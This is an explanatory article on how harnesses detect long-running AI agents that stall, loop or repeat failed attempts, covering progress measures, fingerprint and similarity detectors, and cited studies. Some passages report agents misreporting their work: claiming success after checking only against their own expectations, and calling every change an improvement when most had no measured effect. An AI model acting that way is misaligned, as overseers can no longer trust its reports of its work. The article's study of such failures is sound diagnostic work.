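# How to tell whether a long-running AI agent is making progress or only doing new-looking things

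## What progress is, and why new-looking steps are not evidence of it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command, editing a file or searching the web, and reading the results. The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness or scaffold, turns that text into a tool call, adds the result to the history and passes the history back to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop continues until the model outputs that the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A step is one action and its result. A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt at a task, including its messages, actions and results.

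Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Anyone who wants to intervene before a run ends can judge only from its prefix, the part that has happened so far. Some failures are obvious from a prefix, such as when the agent sends the same command forty times and gets the same error each time. Failure is harder to detect when the agent does something different at every step but gets no closer to its goal. For example, it might rewrite one function in six ways or read many pages on the wrong subject.

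### What failed runs cost

Failed runs tend to be long, which is the usual reason for wanting to catch them early. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared run lengths for three coding agents (OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus) on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects, where a run succeeds if the agent's patch passes the project's tests. On both task sets, Lite and Verified, each agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones. The difference ranged from 12.6% (SWE-agent on Lite) to 82.5% (OpenHands on Verified, where failures averaged 99 entries and successes 54). Each thought, action and result counts as a separate entry, so the percentages are easier to compare with other work than the counts are. The agent versions date from October 2024 to August 2025, and newer models have since overtaken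 them.

In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap among agents that operate a computer through its screen. For two small models, failed runs took 2.8 and 2.5 times as many steps as successful ones.

A long run is not necessarily a failing run. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 SWE-bench tasks. Each agent's failures were longer than its own successes, by 14.0% to 111.9%, but task difficulty alone could explain this gap, because hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. Among runs of the same task, agents that solved it took more steps on average (44.0) than agents that failed (39.6). Differences between agents could explain this result, since strong agents are more likely to solve a task and may also do more checking.

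Some failed runs are also short. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) tested nine models on chains of engineering requests, with a budget of two to four hours per request. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. A run's length depends on how hard the task is and probably on how thorough the agent is, so length by itself is a poor sign of failure. A cap on steps limits spending, but it doesn't catch runs that stop early, and it does little to identify which long runs should continue.

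### Value and progress

What a watcher would like to know is how good the run's chances still are. Value is the probability that the agent will succeed, given the run so far and the budget left. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, write it as

V(h_t) = Pr(Y = 1 | h_t, π, B − t)

where h_t is the history after t steps, Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, π is the agent, and B − t is what remains of a budget of B steps. Progress at step t is the change in value that the step brings, V(h_t) − V(h_{t−1}). A stall is a stretch of steps that does not raise value.

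*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed this measure of progress for steps in mathematical reasoning. The measure comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called advantage. Earlier work had mostly graded each step for correctness or relevance. Setlur and colleagues objected that a model may need repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer, so a grader that penalizes such steps can penalize useful ones.

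Value is the chance of success from a given position, and progress is the change in value that a step produces, so a step can do harm and still end at a high value. In one example, a step from a strong position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a weaker position raises it by 0.20. A search that keeps the position with the higher value will keep the harmful step. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents, since a high score may reflect an easy situation as much as a good action, and the change in value isolates the action. A stall detector should measure this change, because a run on an easy task can stall at a value of 0.8 while a run on a hard task advances from 0.05 to 0.15.

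The changes in V over a finished run add up to Y − V(h_0), where Y is the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and V(h_0) is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task. If an agent solves a task in 40% of its attempts, every successful run gains 0.6 in total and every failed run loses 0.4. Runs with the same result can still differ in which steps produce the gains and losses.

Under this definition, value depends on the particular agent and its budget. The same half-repaired program may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.2 for a weak one, and a step that accomplishes nothing can still lower value because it uses up budget. Shen and colleagues found signs of this budget effect when they re-measured ten failed runs with the full budget restored at every point. In six runs, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position. Where the results differed, the drop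 moved later, so part of a late loss was due only to the shrinking budget.

The other feature of value is that it already takes into account what the agent will probably do. *AgentPRM* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has to post on a website and first opens the login page. This takes the agent away from the target page, so a measure of distance to the target would show a loss. Value doesn't fall, since logging in is a necessary step. It need not rise much either, because if the agent was always going to log in, its chances of success before the click already included the click. Healthy runs therefore contain many steps that barely change value, which is why a stall is defined over a stretch of steps.

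Nobody can measure value directly during a live run. Shen and colleagues estimated it afterward by restarting the agent many times from points along a failed run and counting how often it succeeded. Every practical detector relies on a substitute that takes less compute to measure.

### An invented example

In this invented run, a program returns wrong answers because it reads from a stale cache, a store of saved results that it should have refreshed. The task has four fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the fix and should pass after it. One passes early, at step 4, because it happens to run first, before the cache holds anything out of date.

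| Steps | What the agent does | Tests passing | Value afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Reads code and reproduces the bug | 1 of 4 | 0.30 | |
| 5–10 | Makes six different edits to the wrong file; the same assertion failure follows each | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 11 | Adds a log line, whose output exposes the stale cache | 1 of 4 | 0.70 | +0.45 |
| 12 | Fixes the cache | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | +0.30 |

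Steps 5 to 10 are a stall. Nothing new is broken by the end, but the agent has used six steps of its budget, and the history from which the model chooses its next action is now full of attempts based on a wrong idea.

Step 11 makes the most progress in the whole run because the agent learns where the fault lies instead of making a seventh wrong edit, but the tests don't measure this. A score based on the state of the work misses it too. *ProCredit* (2026), a method for training agents, rewards each turn by the change in a set of checks on the task's state, so a turn that leaves the checks unchanged, such as a query, gets a progress reward of zero. The method partly compensates by also crediting each turn with the progress that comes after it, so a query followed by a breakthrough still gets a share. This works in training because the run is already over, but a detector that has only the steps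 up to step 11 can't use later progress to judge it.

### Novelty is a separate quantity

Novelty is how much a step differs from earlier steps in its text, tool, arguments or target. It is an attractive stand-in for progress because a program can compute it from the prefix alone. But novelty doesn't measure a step's value, because it only compares the step with the past, while value concerns the future. Both new and repeated steps can be productive or unproductive.

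Step 11 of the invented run is new and productive. So is a good experiment that fails. Suppose an agent is training a model whose error won't fall, and it suspects that the cause is either the learning rate or corrupted data. It lowers the learning rate and reruns the training, but the error doesn't change. The log records a failure, but the agent has ruled out one of the two suspected causes. If it has budget for one more repair and would otherwise have guessed, its chance of choosing the right one has risen from about a half to nearly one. This is true only if the agent draws the conclusion. If it goes on to try four more learning rates, it has gained nothing from the result.

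Repeated steps can be productive too. Suppose an agent starts a twenty-minute build and sends the same status command every two minutes. The first nine replies are identical, and the tenth reports that the build has finished. None of the first nine checks raised the value, but the sequence as a whole did. A harness that stops a run after three identical calls would have ended this one even though it was going well. A repeat is worth flagging when nothing could have changed since the previous call, such as when the agent reruns a failed test on the same code.

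Many steps that are new but unproductive are varied repetition, meaning that they differ on the surface but try the same idea and meet the same obstacle. Steps 5 to 10 of the invented run are examples, and similar steps occur in real runs. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) has a category, "UnresolvedRetry", for several consecutive edits to one file that all fail to produce a successful change. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent working on the mathematics library SymPy that ran one test eight times between steps 131 and 139. The agent changed the output filter or the search keyword between runs but never isolated the cause of the two errors it was investigating.

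A step can also be new, look like an advance and do harm. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzle games in which a legal move can make a level unsolvable without warning. In one game, the player frees boards by moving screws into a few spare holes, and loses the level when no spare holes are left. On one hard level, the agent and a verified solution both removed four boards in three moves and had two spare holes left. The solution's next move released three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent instead filled its remaining holes and got stuck with 20 of 24 boards still attached. It followed the same path in 10 of 12 retries.

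In another of their games, the player slides around a maze to paint every cell. The last cells are reachable only by sliding over painted ones, so even good play includes moves that paint nothing. In unsolved attempts, only 15% of valid moves in the last fifth of the board painted a new cell, while 30% returned to an exact earlier state. The other 70% or so led to a state the agent had never visited. In solved attempts, 50% painted a new cell and 6% returned to an earlier state. Zhang and colleagues did not match the two groups for difficulty, so the contrast between them is only suggestive, but the 70% figure does not depend on that comparison.

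The same thing happens in open-ended work. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly change a product while a hidden simulator of the product's users measured the real effect. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured effect was zero or negative in 56% of them.

A harmful step can also look ordinary. Shen and colleagues located the largest drop in value in each of 47 failed SWE-bench runs. The median drop came 28% of the way through, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit. The step was usually an ordinary read. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent towards the wrong class, and the success rate of restarts fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Their method often misidentifies the exact step (in simulations it found the right one only 28% of the time), and in 30 of the 47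 runs the value declined over several steps. Even so, a step can be new, such as searching a file for the first time, and still reduce the agent's chance of success.

The visible signs of failure usually appear well after the decisive error. For *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7, were past recovery by about step 12, and showed the first outward sign of it around step 16. "Past recovery" means only that the annotators, who knew how each run ended, saw no recovery afterwards. A typical failing agent therefore spent several steps doing new, orderly work after its run was past recovery.

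### Scoring a detector

Any detector will make mistakes because it works from a substitute for value. One measure of how well it does is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. Suppose a detector gives risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three runs that go on to fail, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that succeed. There are six ways to pair a failed run with a successful one, and the failed run has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector can raise its pooled AUROC, which is computed over many tasks together, partly by recognising hard tasks. A within-task AUROC avoids this by comparing only runs of the same task by the same model.

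AUROC measures how well a detector ranks runs, but an alarm also needs a threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector in the same example flags the runs scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. It catches two of the three failures and wrongly flags one of the two successes. The false-positive rate, which is the share of healthy cases that a detector wrongly flags, is therefore 50%.

A detector's false-alarm rate can be much higher per run than per step. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy steps and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run of 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

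Even a per-run false-positive rate needs to be considered alongside the number of runs that fail. If 20 of 100 runs will fail, a detector that catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the 80 good runs raises 15 correct alarms and 8 false ones. A harness that halts a run at every alarm would then stop 8 good runs.

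## Detecting exact repetition

The simplest proxy for a step's value is a count of how often the agent has already made the same call. A harness can update this count after every step without a second model or any knowledge of the task.

The harness first normalises each tool call so that differences in formatting don't matter. It sorts the arguments by name, because a search for "cache" in the folder "src" is the same search whichever argument the model writes first. It also strips spare whitespace and drops anything that changes on every call, such as an ID. Then it passes the tool name and arguments through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string that serves as the call's fingerprint. Identical calls get the same fingerprint. Changing one character produces an unrelated fingerprint, so comparing fingerprints can't show that two calls are nearly the same.

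The harness keeps the fingerprints of recent calls, say the last 20, and counts how many match the newest one. With a threshold of three, the third identical call within 20 steps raises an alarm. The harness then either adds a warning to the history or ends the run.

The window and the threshold affect both what the detector misses and what it wrongly flags. A window of 20 steps misses an agent that returns to the same dead end every 25 steps, while a much longer window with the same threshold flags an agent for opening one file three times in a long session. Some harnesses count only consecutive matches, so they never flag an agent that alternates between two commands, because each step resets the count.

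### Rules in use

The coding agent OpenHands has a stuck detector, on by default, that checks the history since the user's last message for five patterns, such as alternating between two commands. The detector ignores IDs and usage metrics but compares the thought the model wrote before acting, so it treats the same command with a reworded thought as a different action.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more lenient rule. Its harness sends one reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run only after eight identical calls that all fail. The study kept this rule fixed while varying other parts of the harness, so its results don't show whether the rule helped. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) lists "doom loop detection" among the safety mechanisms of OpenDev, an open-source terminal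 agent, along with a cap on iterations.

The strictest definition comes from research on training. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop if the agent made the same call at any earlier point in the run and got exactly the same observation.

| Rule | What must match | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Action and observation | 4 times | Flags the run as stuck and can halt it |
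| | Action, with an error each time | 3 times | Same |
| | Agent messages with no user input between them | 3 in a row | Same |
| | Two action–observation pairs in alternation | 6 cycles | Same |
| | Context-window errors | Repeated | Same |
| Fan and colleagues | Tool name and arguments | 5 in a row | One reminder |
| | Tool name and arguments, all calls failing | 8 in a row | Ends the run |
| Chen and colleagues | Call and observation, anywhere in the run | 1 repeat | Labels the step for training |

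### Adding the observation to the fingerprint

Chen and colleagues give step t the signature x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t), where a_t is the tool call, κ normalises its whitespace and argument order, and o_t is the observation. Step t is a loop if x_t = x_i for some earlier step i. In one of their runs, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It asked three times for the next unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time, because it had never marked that server as visited. The second and third requests are loops. If the agent had marked the server as visited, the same request would have returned new coordinates and would not have been a loop.

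Including the observation in a fingerprint, along with the call, makes a large difference to what a detector flags. When Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into interactive tasks, 24.9% of the model's steps repeated an earlier call and got the same observation. Another 10.6% repeated a call and got something new. A fingerprint of the call alone would flag both groups, even though about 30% of those repeats returned new information.

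An identical observation can still be informative, however. If a test fails in the same way after a real edit, the failure shows that the edit didn't fix the problem. *DeLoop* counts the second test run as a loop because its definition leaves out the edit between the two runs.

### The rules applied to the stale-cache run

In the invented stale-cache run, the same assertion failure follows each of the six wrong edits. If each step applies an edit and runs the tests in a single command, all six commands differ, so fingerprints that include the call never match, whatever the threshold, and none of the OpenHands patterns fits.

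Matching on the observation alone works here. The third identical failure comes at step 7, so a warning then could prevent three more useless edits. Ending the run at step 7 would be a mistake, since this agent goes on to succeed. The harness should restrict such a rule to failures, because many commands print nothing when they succeed, so three silent successes in a row mean very little.

The result changes if the harness records the edit and the test run as separate steps. The test command is then identical every time. Any of the three fingerprints in the next table will match it if the harness counts all matches within a window, not only consecutive ones. The table assumes a window of 20 and a threshold of three, and adds two healthy cases for comparison.

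| Case | Call only | Call and observation | Failure output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale-cache run, edit and test in one command | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm at third failure |
| Stale-cache run, tests as a separate call | Alarm at third test run | Alarm at third test run | Alarm at third test run |
| Status checks on a build that is still running normally | False alarm at third check | False alarm at third check | No alarm |
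| Tests after real edits, with fewer failures each time | False alarm at third test run | No alarm | No alarm |

Matching on failure output comes out best in these four cases, but it is easy to break. Test programs often print how long they took, and an edit that adds a line near the top of a file shifts every line number in the error message below it. Either change gives the same failure a new fingerprint. The harness can mask these details before hashing, but masking too much makes different results look identical. If it replaces every number with a placeholder, "3 failed, 1 passed" and "1 failed, 3 passed" become the same text, and the detector flags an agent that has just fixed two tests.

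An agent that is making progress can also get the same error many times. If a program won't compile until the agent has renamed a function in five files, the first four edits may all produce the same error.

Polling can also trigger false alarms under the rules in use. The earlier agent gets the same reply every two minutes while its build runs. If its thoughts are also identical, the OpenHands detector flags it at the fourth check, eight minutes into a build that is going well. Fan and colleagues' harness would send a reminder at the fifth check but would never end the run, because the status calls succeed. A harness can avoid the false alarm by exempting status commands or by giving the agent a command that waits until the build is done.

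### How common exact repeats are

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by a network of government AI safety institutes. They ran two unnamed open models, probably from 2025 or earlier, on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent solves a security puzzle to find a hidden string. They flagged runs in which the agent called the same tool with the same arguments for at least three turns in a row, which happened in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of the other's.

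The rule ignores the output of each action, so these figures may include some healthy runs. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent typing "HEAD NORTH" three times into an interactive program, which could be a loop or three moves across a map.

Web agents repeat themselves more. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude 4.5 models, on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, with a limit of 100 steps. Under normal conditions, 58.4% of runs contained at least two identical actions in a row, and the longest streak was 54. The study's repetition percentages all correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 149, so they probably come from one run per task and not from all eight models.

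Two identical actions in a row is a low threshold, since an agent that scrolls down a page twice will meet it. In one variant of the test, Bai and colleagues made actions fail at random 35% of the time, and the share of runs with a repeat rose to 83.2%. Clicking again is the right response to a click that failed by chance, so much of this increase may be sensible behaviour. In another variant, some buttons needed a double click, with nothing to indicate this. Repeats then appeared in 96.0% of runs, and one agent performed the same action 92 times in a row, which is hard to explain as anything but a stall. Agents passed 26.2% of the checkpoints in this variant, compared with about 54% under normal conditions.

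Repetition also depends on how much of its history the model can still read. Long runs outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so many harnesses replace older steps with a summary. On CodeGym, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same observation in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. To test the cause, Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest call at 300 points in these runs. The model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there.

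The effect appears in larger models too. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of runs with its full history and in 34.3% when the harness summarised that history. Asking for summaries that list every past action didn't stop Qwen3-8B from looping in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs.

These percentages can't be ranked because each study used a different rule. But they show that exact repeats are common enough to be worth checking for, at least in the models tested.

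### Whether a repeat means that the run will fail

Runs with loops fail more often. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with summaries, 47.6% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 11.7% of runs without one. Across the 300 tasks, that is about 103 runs with a loop, of which 49 failed, and 197 without, of which 23 failed. A harness that ended every run at its first exact repeat would have stopped 49 of the 72 failing runs, but also 54 of the 228 that went on to succeed, a false-positive rate of about 24%. A threshold of four repeats, as in OpenHands, would presumably flag fewer runs of both kinds.

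Part of the gap in failure rates may also come from task difficulty, since hard tasks produce longer runs with more chances to repeat a call. A result from Qwen3-8B suggests that looping itself doesn't explain the whole gap. When the model had its full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in runs with an exact loop as in runs without one. For runs in which a repeated call returned something new, the ratio was 2.00. Near-duplicate calls were more common in successful runs, which is one reason Chen and colleagues kept to exact repeats.

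They then tried to train the model not to loop. Whenever an agent looped and later did something else, they paired the looping action with the first later action that was neither a loop nor the same call. They trained the model to prefer the later action, given the history just before the loop. This doesn't require knowing whether the run succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

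| Model | Runs with a loop, before → after | Task success, before → after | Steps per task, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.00 → 4.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.28 → 8.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.54 → 8.82 |

For the smallest model, removing nearly all the loops cut the number of steps by two thirds and left its success rate about the same. Most of its looping runs were apparently going to fail anyway, and the training made them fail sooner. In a further test that supports this reading, Chen and colleagues restarted the 8B model at 250 points where it had looped. After training, it repeated the call less often (6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%), but it was no more likely to take the action that had originally broken the loop. It declared the task finished more often (24.0% of the time, up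 from 3.6%).

Training raised the success rates of the two larger models by about seven points each. This recovered most of the roughly nine points they had lost when they worked from summaries instead of the full history. Loops seem to hurt most when the agent could otherwise do the task.

There was no sign that simpler responses to a loop helped the 8B model solve more tasks. One version of the harness refused to run a repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block (69.8%), and its success rate was 25.3%, compared with the original 25.1%. The success rate was 23.7% when a stuck detector triggered a reminder and 21.7% when it ended the run. With 300 tasks, differences of two or three points could be chance.

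### Loops in the harness, and limits on steps and cost

Some loops come from the code around the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent's source code, without running it, for paths that could call a model or tool repeatedly with no effective limit. They scanned 6,549 public repositories and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 of them (0.7%). Alerts from two other methods led them to seven more faults that IAL-Scan had missed, so the true share is somewhat higher. The study doesn't show how often these faults lead to runaway loops.

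The most common fault, with 17 cases, was a retry with no cap. In one project, the code asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the code discards the error and asks again, repeating until an answer parses. An assistant published by NVIDIA had a related fault. When the model returned an empty answer and no tool call, the code added a message asking for a real output and tried again without limit. A detector that hashes tool calls would miss this loop because the model never makes a tool call.

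In all 68 faults, the repeated path had no firm limit, although popular agent frameworks offer a setting for one. The limit also has to be on the right loop. If an outer loop keeps restarting an agent until an evaluator approves the result, a cap of 20 turns on the agent ends each attempt, but the outer loop can keep starting new ones.

A limit on steps, tokens or money eventually stops every kind of stall, including varied repetition that no fingerprint will match. But it doesn't detect a stall, because the count rises whether or not a step is useful. In the stale-cache run, a cap of ten steps would stop the agent just before the log line that exposes the fault, while a cap of 300 would let it keep editing the wrong file for hundreds of steps.

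Reaching a limit doesn't show that the agent needed a larger budget, either. One of the two models in the joint testing exercise used up its budget of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, the harder of the two task sets. When Seah and colleagues doubled the budget, its success rate barely changed. On both task sets, the gains from extra tokens had levelled off before the first million, so a lower cap would have saved money with little loss of success. The researchers could work that out only after the runs had finished, by checking how many tokens each successful run had used.

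## Detecting the same attempt in a different form

Fingerprints must match exactly, so an agent that rewords a search or edits a different line goes undetected. Other detectors measure how similar two steps are and flag those above a threshold. Some compare the words of each step, while others compare the order of actions, the rough shape of part of the run, or the purpose of each step. A detector that ignores more surface detail can catch more varied repetition but also flags more healthy work.

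### Overlap in words and meaning

When Seah and colleagues examined transcripts from their security tests, one of the behaviours they looked for was unproductive search, which includes repetitive actions. A simple way to measure repetition in an agent's reasoning is Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct words that two texts have in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of words in two steps. The top of the fraction is the number of words that appear in both, and the bottom is the number that appear in either. The detector compares the newest step with each recent one and raises an alarm if any pair scores above a threshold, such as 75%.

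Suppose at step 5 of the stale-cache run the agent writes "The report shows the wrong total so I will fix the rounding". The table compares this sentence with two possible versions of step 6, and adds a pair from an agent working through a list of learning rates.

| First step | Second step | Shared words / all words | J | Alarm at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report shows the wrong total so I will fix the rounding | The report shows the wrong total so I will fix the sorting | 9 / 11 | 0.82 | Yes |
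| Same | Still failing, so maybe the rows are out of order | 2 / 18 | 0.11 | No |
| Set the learning rate to 0.001 and rerun the training | Set the learning rate to 0.01 and rerun the training | 8 / 10 | 0.80 | Yes |

The detector catches the first pair but misses the second, although both describe another wrong edit to the same file. It also flags the learning-rate pair, which may be a sensible search, because an agent that tries ten values in order will write almost the same sentence ten times. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the learning-rate pair scores far higher than the reworded pair, and any threshold low enough to catch the rewording will also flag the search.

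Comparing meanings instead of words solves half of this problem. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two descriptions of the same idea can therefore match even if they share few words. But the learning-rate sentences still match, since they mean nearly the same thing.

Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, used both kinds of comparison. They trained small models to imitate successful runs by GPT-4.1 on mathematics and web-research questions, and found that the small models kept recycling searches and code that had already failed. To measure this, they gave every turn after the first a stagnation score from 0 to 1, calculated in three ways:

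- The lexical score uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.
- The semantic score compares embeddings.
- For the third score, GPT-5.4 reads the run and rates each turn. A completely new direction gets 0 and a verbatim copy of a failed action gets 1.

The first two scores use the highest similarity to any earlier turn, so they also detect loops that take several turns to repeat.

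The three scores agreed closely, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. Cao and colleagues concluded that under severe stagnation all three measure the same failure. But the instructions to GPT-5.4 define stagnation as repeating earlier strategies, so its score is another measure of similarity. An agent that keeps opening new but irrelevant pages could score low on all three.

The scores were still useful in training. Cao and colleagues trained each small model to prefer GPT-4.1's run on a question to its own. They gave this preference more weight if the small model's run had stagnated more than GPT-4.1's or ended in a wrong answer. Across eight models, this method raised average accuracy by 4.7 points over plain imitation on the kinds of task used in training, and by 4.9 points on other benchmarks. It also cut the number of turns by 11.6%.

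However, most of the gain didn't depend on the stagnation score. Cao and colleagues tested three of the models with only wrong answers strengthening the push. This raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 74.2% to 76.4%, and adding the stagnation score raised it to 78.0%. For the other two models, the score added 1.0 and 1.4 points.

Forcing the model to vary its wording helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. A common setting called a repetition penalty makes a model less likely to reuse words it has already produced. Cao and colleagues tried three strengths of this penalty on two models, using the web-research questions. The only gain was 0.4 points, for a Llama model at the mildest strength. At the strongest, the same Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.6%.

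### Repeated sequences of actions

A sequence detector ignores the text of each step and keeps only a symbol for the kind of action. Sequitur, an algorithm from 1997, finds repeated phrases in such a sequence by building a grammar as the symbols arrive. When the same pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice without overlapping, the algorithm replaces both pairs with a new symbol and records a rule for what that symbol stands for. It drops any rule that it now uses only once. The new symbols can also form repeated pairs, so a long repeated phrase eventually shrinks to a single symbol.

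Suppose the harness in the stale-cache run records edits (E) and test runs (T) as separate steps. The six wrong edits then produce the sequence E T E T E T E T E T E T, which Sequitur processes as follows:

1. After four symbols, ET has occurred twice, so the algorithm defines A = ET and the sequence becomes A A.
2. After eight symbols, the sequence is A A A A, so it defines B = AA and the sequence becomes B B.
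3. After twelve symbols, the sequence is B B B.

Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, tested Sequitur on coding agents. Their main detector raises an alarm when a phrase of at least three actions occurs three times in a row. ET is too short to count, so the alarm comes only after the third B, when the agent has made its sixth wrong edit and is about to find the fault by itself. If each edit and its test run form a single command, no alarm comes, because there are only six symbols and the rule needs at least nine.

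Yang and colleagues tried two sets of symbols. In the plain set, each symbol is the name of a tool. In the semantic set, it is one of 13 labels for what the action did and how it turned out, such as a targeted read, an edit, a second edit to the same file, or a failed test run. With these labels, two different tools that do the same job can get the same symbol, and passing tests get a different symbol from failing ones.

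The labels still hide some progress. A test run with three failures gets the same label as a test run with one, so an agent that fixes one test per round can produce the same sequence of labels as an agent that fixes none. The separate label for a second edit also makes the detector slower. In the stale-cache run, the first edit no longer matches the other five, which leaves too few matching rounds to trigger an alarm.

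### Recurring shapes

Matrix Profile finds recurring patterns in a series of numbers, even when the repeats don't match exactly. It takes every window of a fixed length and records the distance to the most similar window elsewhere in the series. A small distance means the pattern in that window recurs.

To use it on agents, Yang and colleagues turned each step into 36 numbers. Of these, 32 encode hashes of the tool name and the arguments. The other four record the length of the agent's thought, the length of the observation, the running time and whether there was an error. The detector takes the three latest windows of w steps, where w is 3, 5 or 8, and measures the distance between each pair:

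d(W, W′) = ‖W − W′‖ / √w

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. If all three distances are 1.10 or less, the detector raises an alarm.

The weights in this scheme determine what counts as similar. Two calls to the same tool with different arguments are at most about 0.64 apart before the other four numbers are added. Calls to different tools are usually about 1.3 apart. Nine calls in a row to one tool can therefore set off the alarm whatever their arguments, if their lengths, running times and error status are similar. Nine training runs at different learning rates could easily meet those conditions.

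The stale-cache stall probably doesn't match the pattern this detector looks for. If each edit and its test run are one command, the stall has only six steps, and the detector needs nine. If they are separate commands, the stall has enough steps, but the three-step windows alternate between starting with an edit and starting with a test run. If edits and test runs use different tools, the steps in neighbouring windows then don't match. They would match with eight-step windows, but the detector would need 24 steps, more than the stall has.

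### How many of these alarms were right

Yang and colleagues first ran a pilot on 30 Python bugs, in which each of two models tried each bug once per configuration. They replayed the detectors on the 60 runs in which the agents had no assistance. The plain version of Sequitur raised 7 loop alarms, the semantic version raised 2 and Matrix Profile raised 55. In other runs, each alarm added a message to the history suggesting that the agent might be in a loop and could try something different. The agents fixed the bug in 40 of the 60 runs without messages, compared with 39 when plain Sequitur triggered the messages, 40 with semantic Sequitur and 38 with Matrix Profile.

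The messages may have had some effect on behaviour. In DeepSeek runs without messages, 89% of Matrix Profile alarms were followed by another loop alarm in the same run, compared with 75% in runs with messages. For the other model, the share fell from 84% to 76%. Each percentage is based on only 17 to 36 alarms, so the differences could be due to chance.

The main study had 1,350 runs on 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java, and 1,080 of those runs used the detectors with some form of assistance. Matrix Profile raised 1,841 alarms in 570 runs, and the semantic version of Sequitur raised 48 alarms in 42 runs. Kimi-K3, a language model, read the steps around each alarm and classified 62% of the Matrix Profile alarms and 60% of the Sequitur alarms as valid.

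The true shares are probably lower. A human expert rechecked 100 of the judge's outputs, which also covered a detector for repeated errors, and changed 12 verdicts from valid to invalid and none from invalid to valid. If the sample had the same mix of verdicts as the full set, about 62 of the 100 were originally judged valid, and the corrections lower that to about 50. The judge also received at most eight steps before each alarm, but an alarm from the longest Matrix Profile windows covers 24.

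Many of the alarms also came in bursts. In one version of the assistance, where a second model wrote advice for the agent, 974 of the 1,124 Matrix Profile alarms came directly before or after another alarm. The three versions with fixed messages had no such bursts, and the judge accepted 70% of their alarms.

None of these figures is a false-positive rate, which would require a count of healthy steps or runs. They also leave out stalls that set off no alarm.

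### Comparing purpose and outcome

A language model can compare steps by their purpose and outcome. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a tool that uses this comparison to diagnose failures in agents' runs. A model first annotates each step with its purpose, reasoning, action and outcome. To detect loops, a model then compares two neighbouring groups of k steps at different points along the run and judges whether the second group repeats the first with no observable progress.

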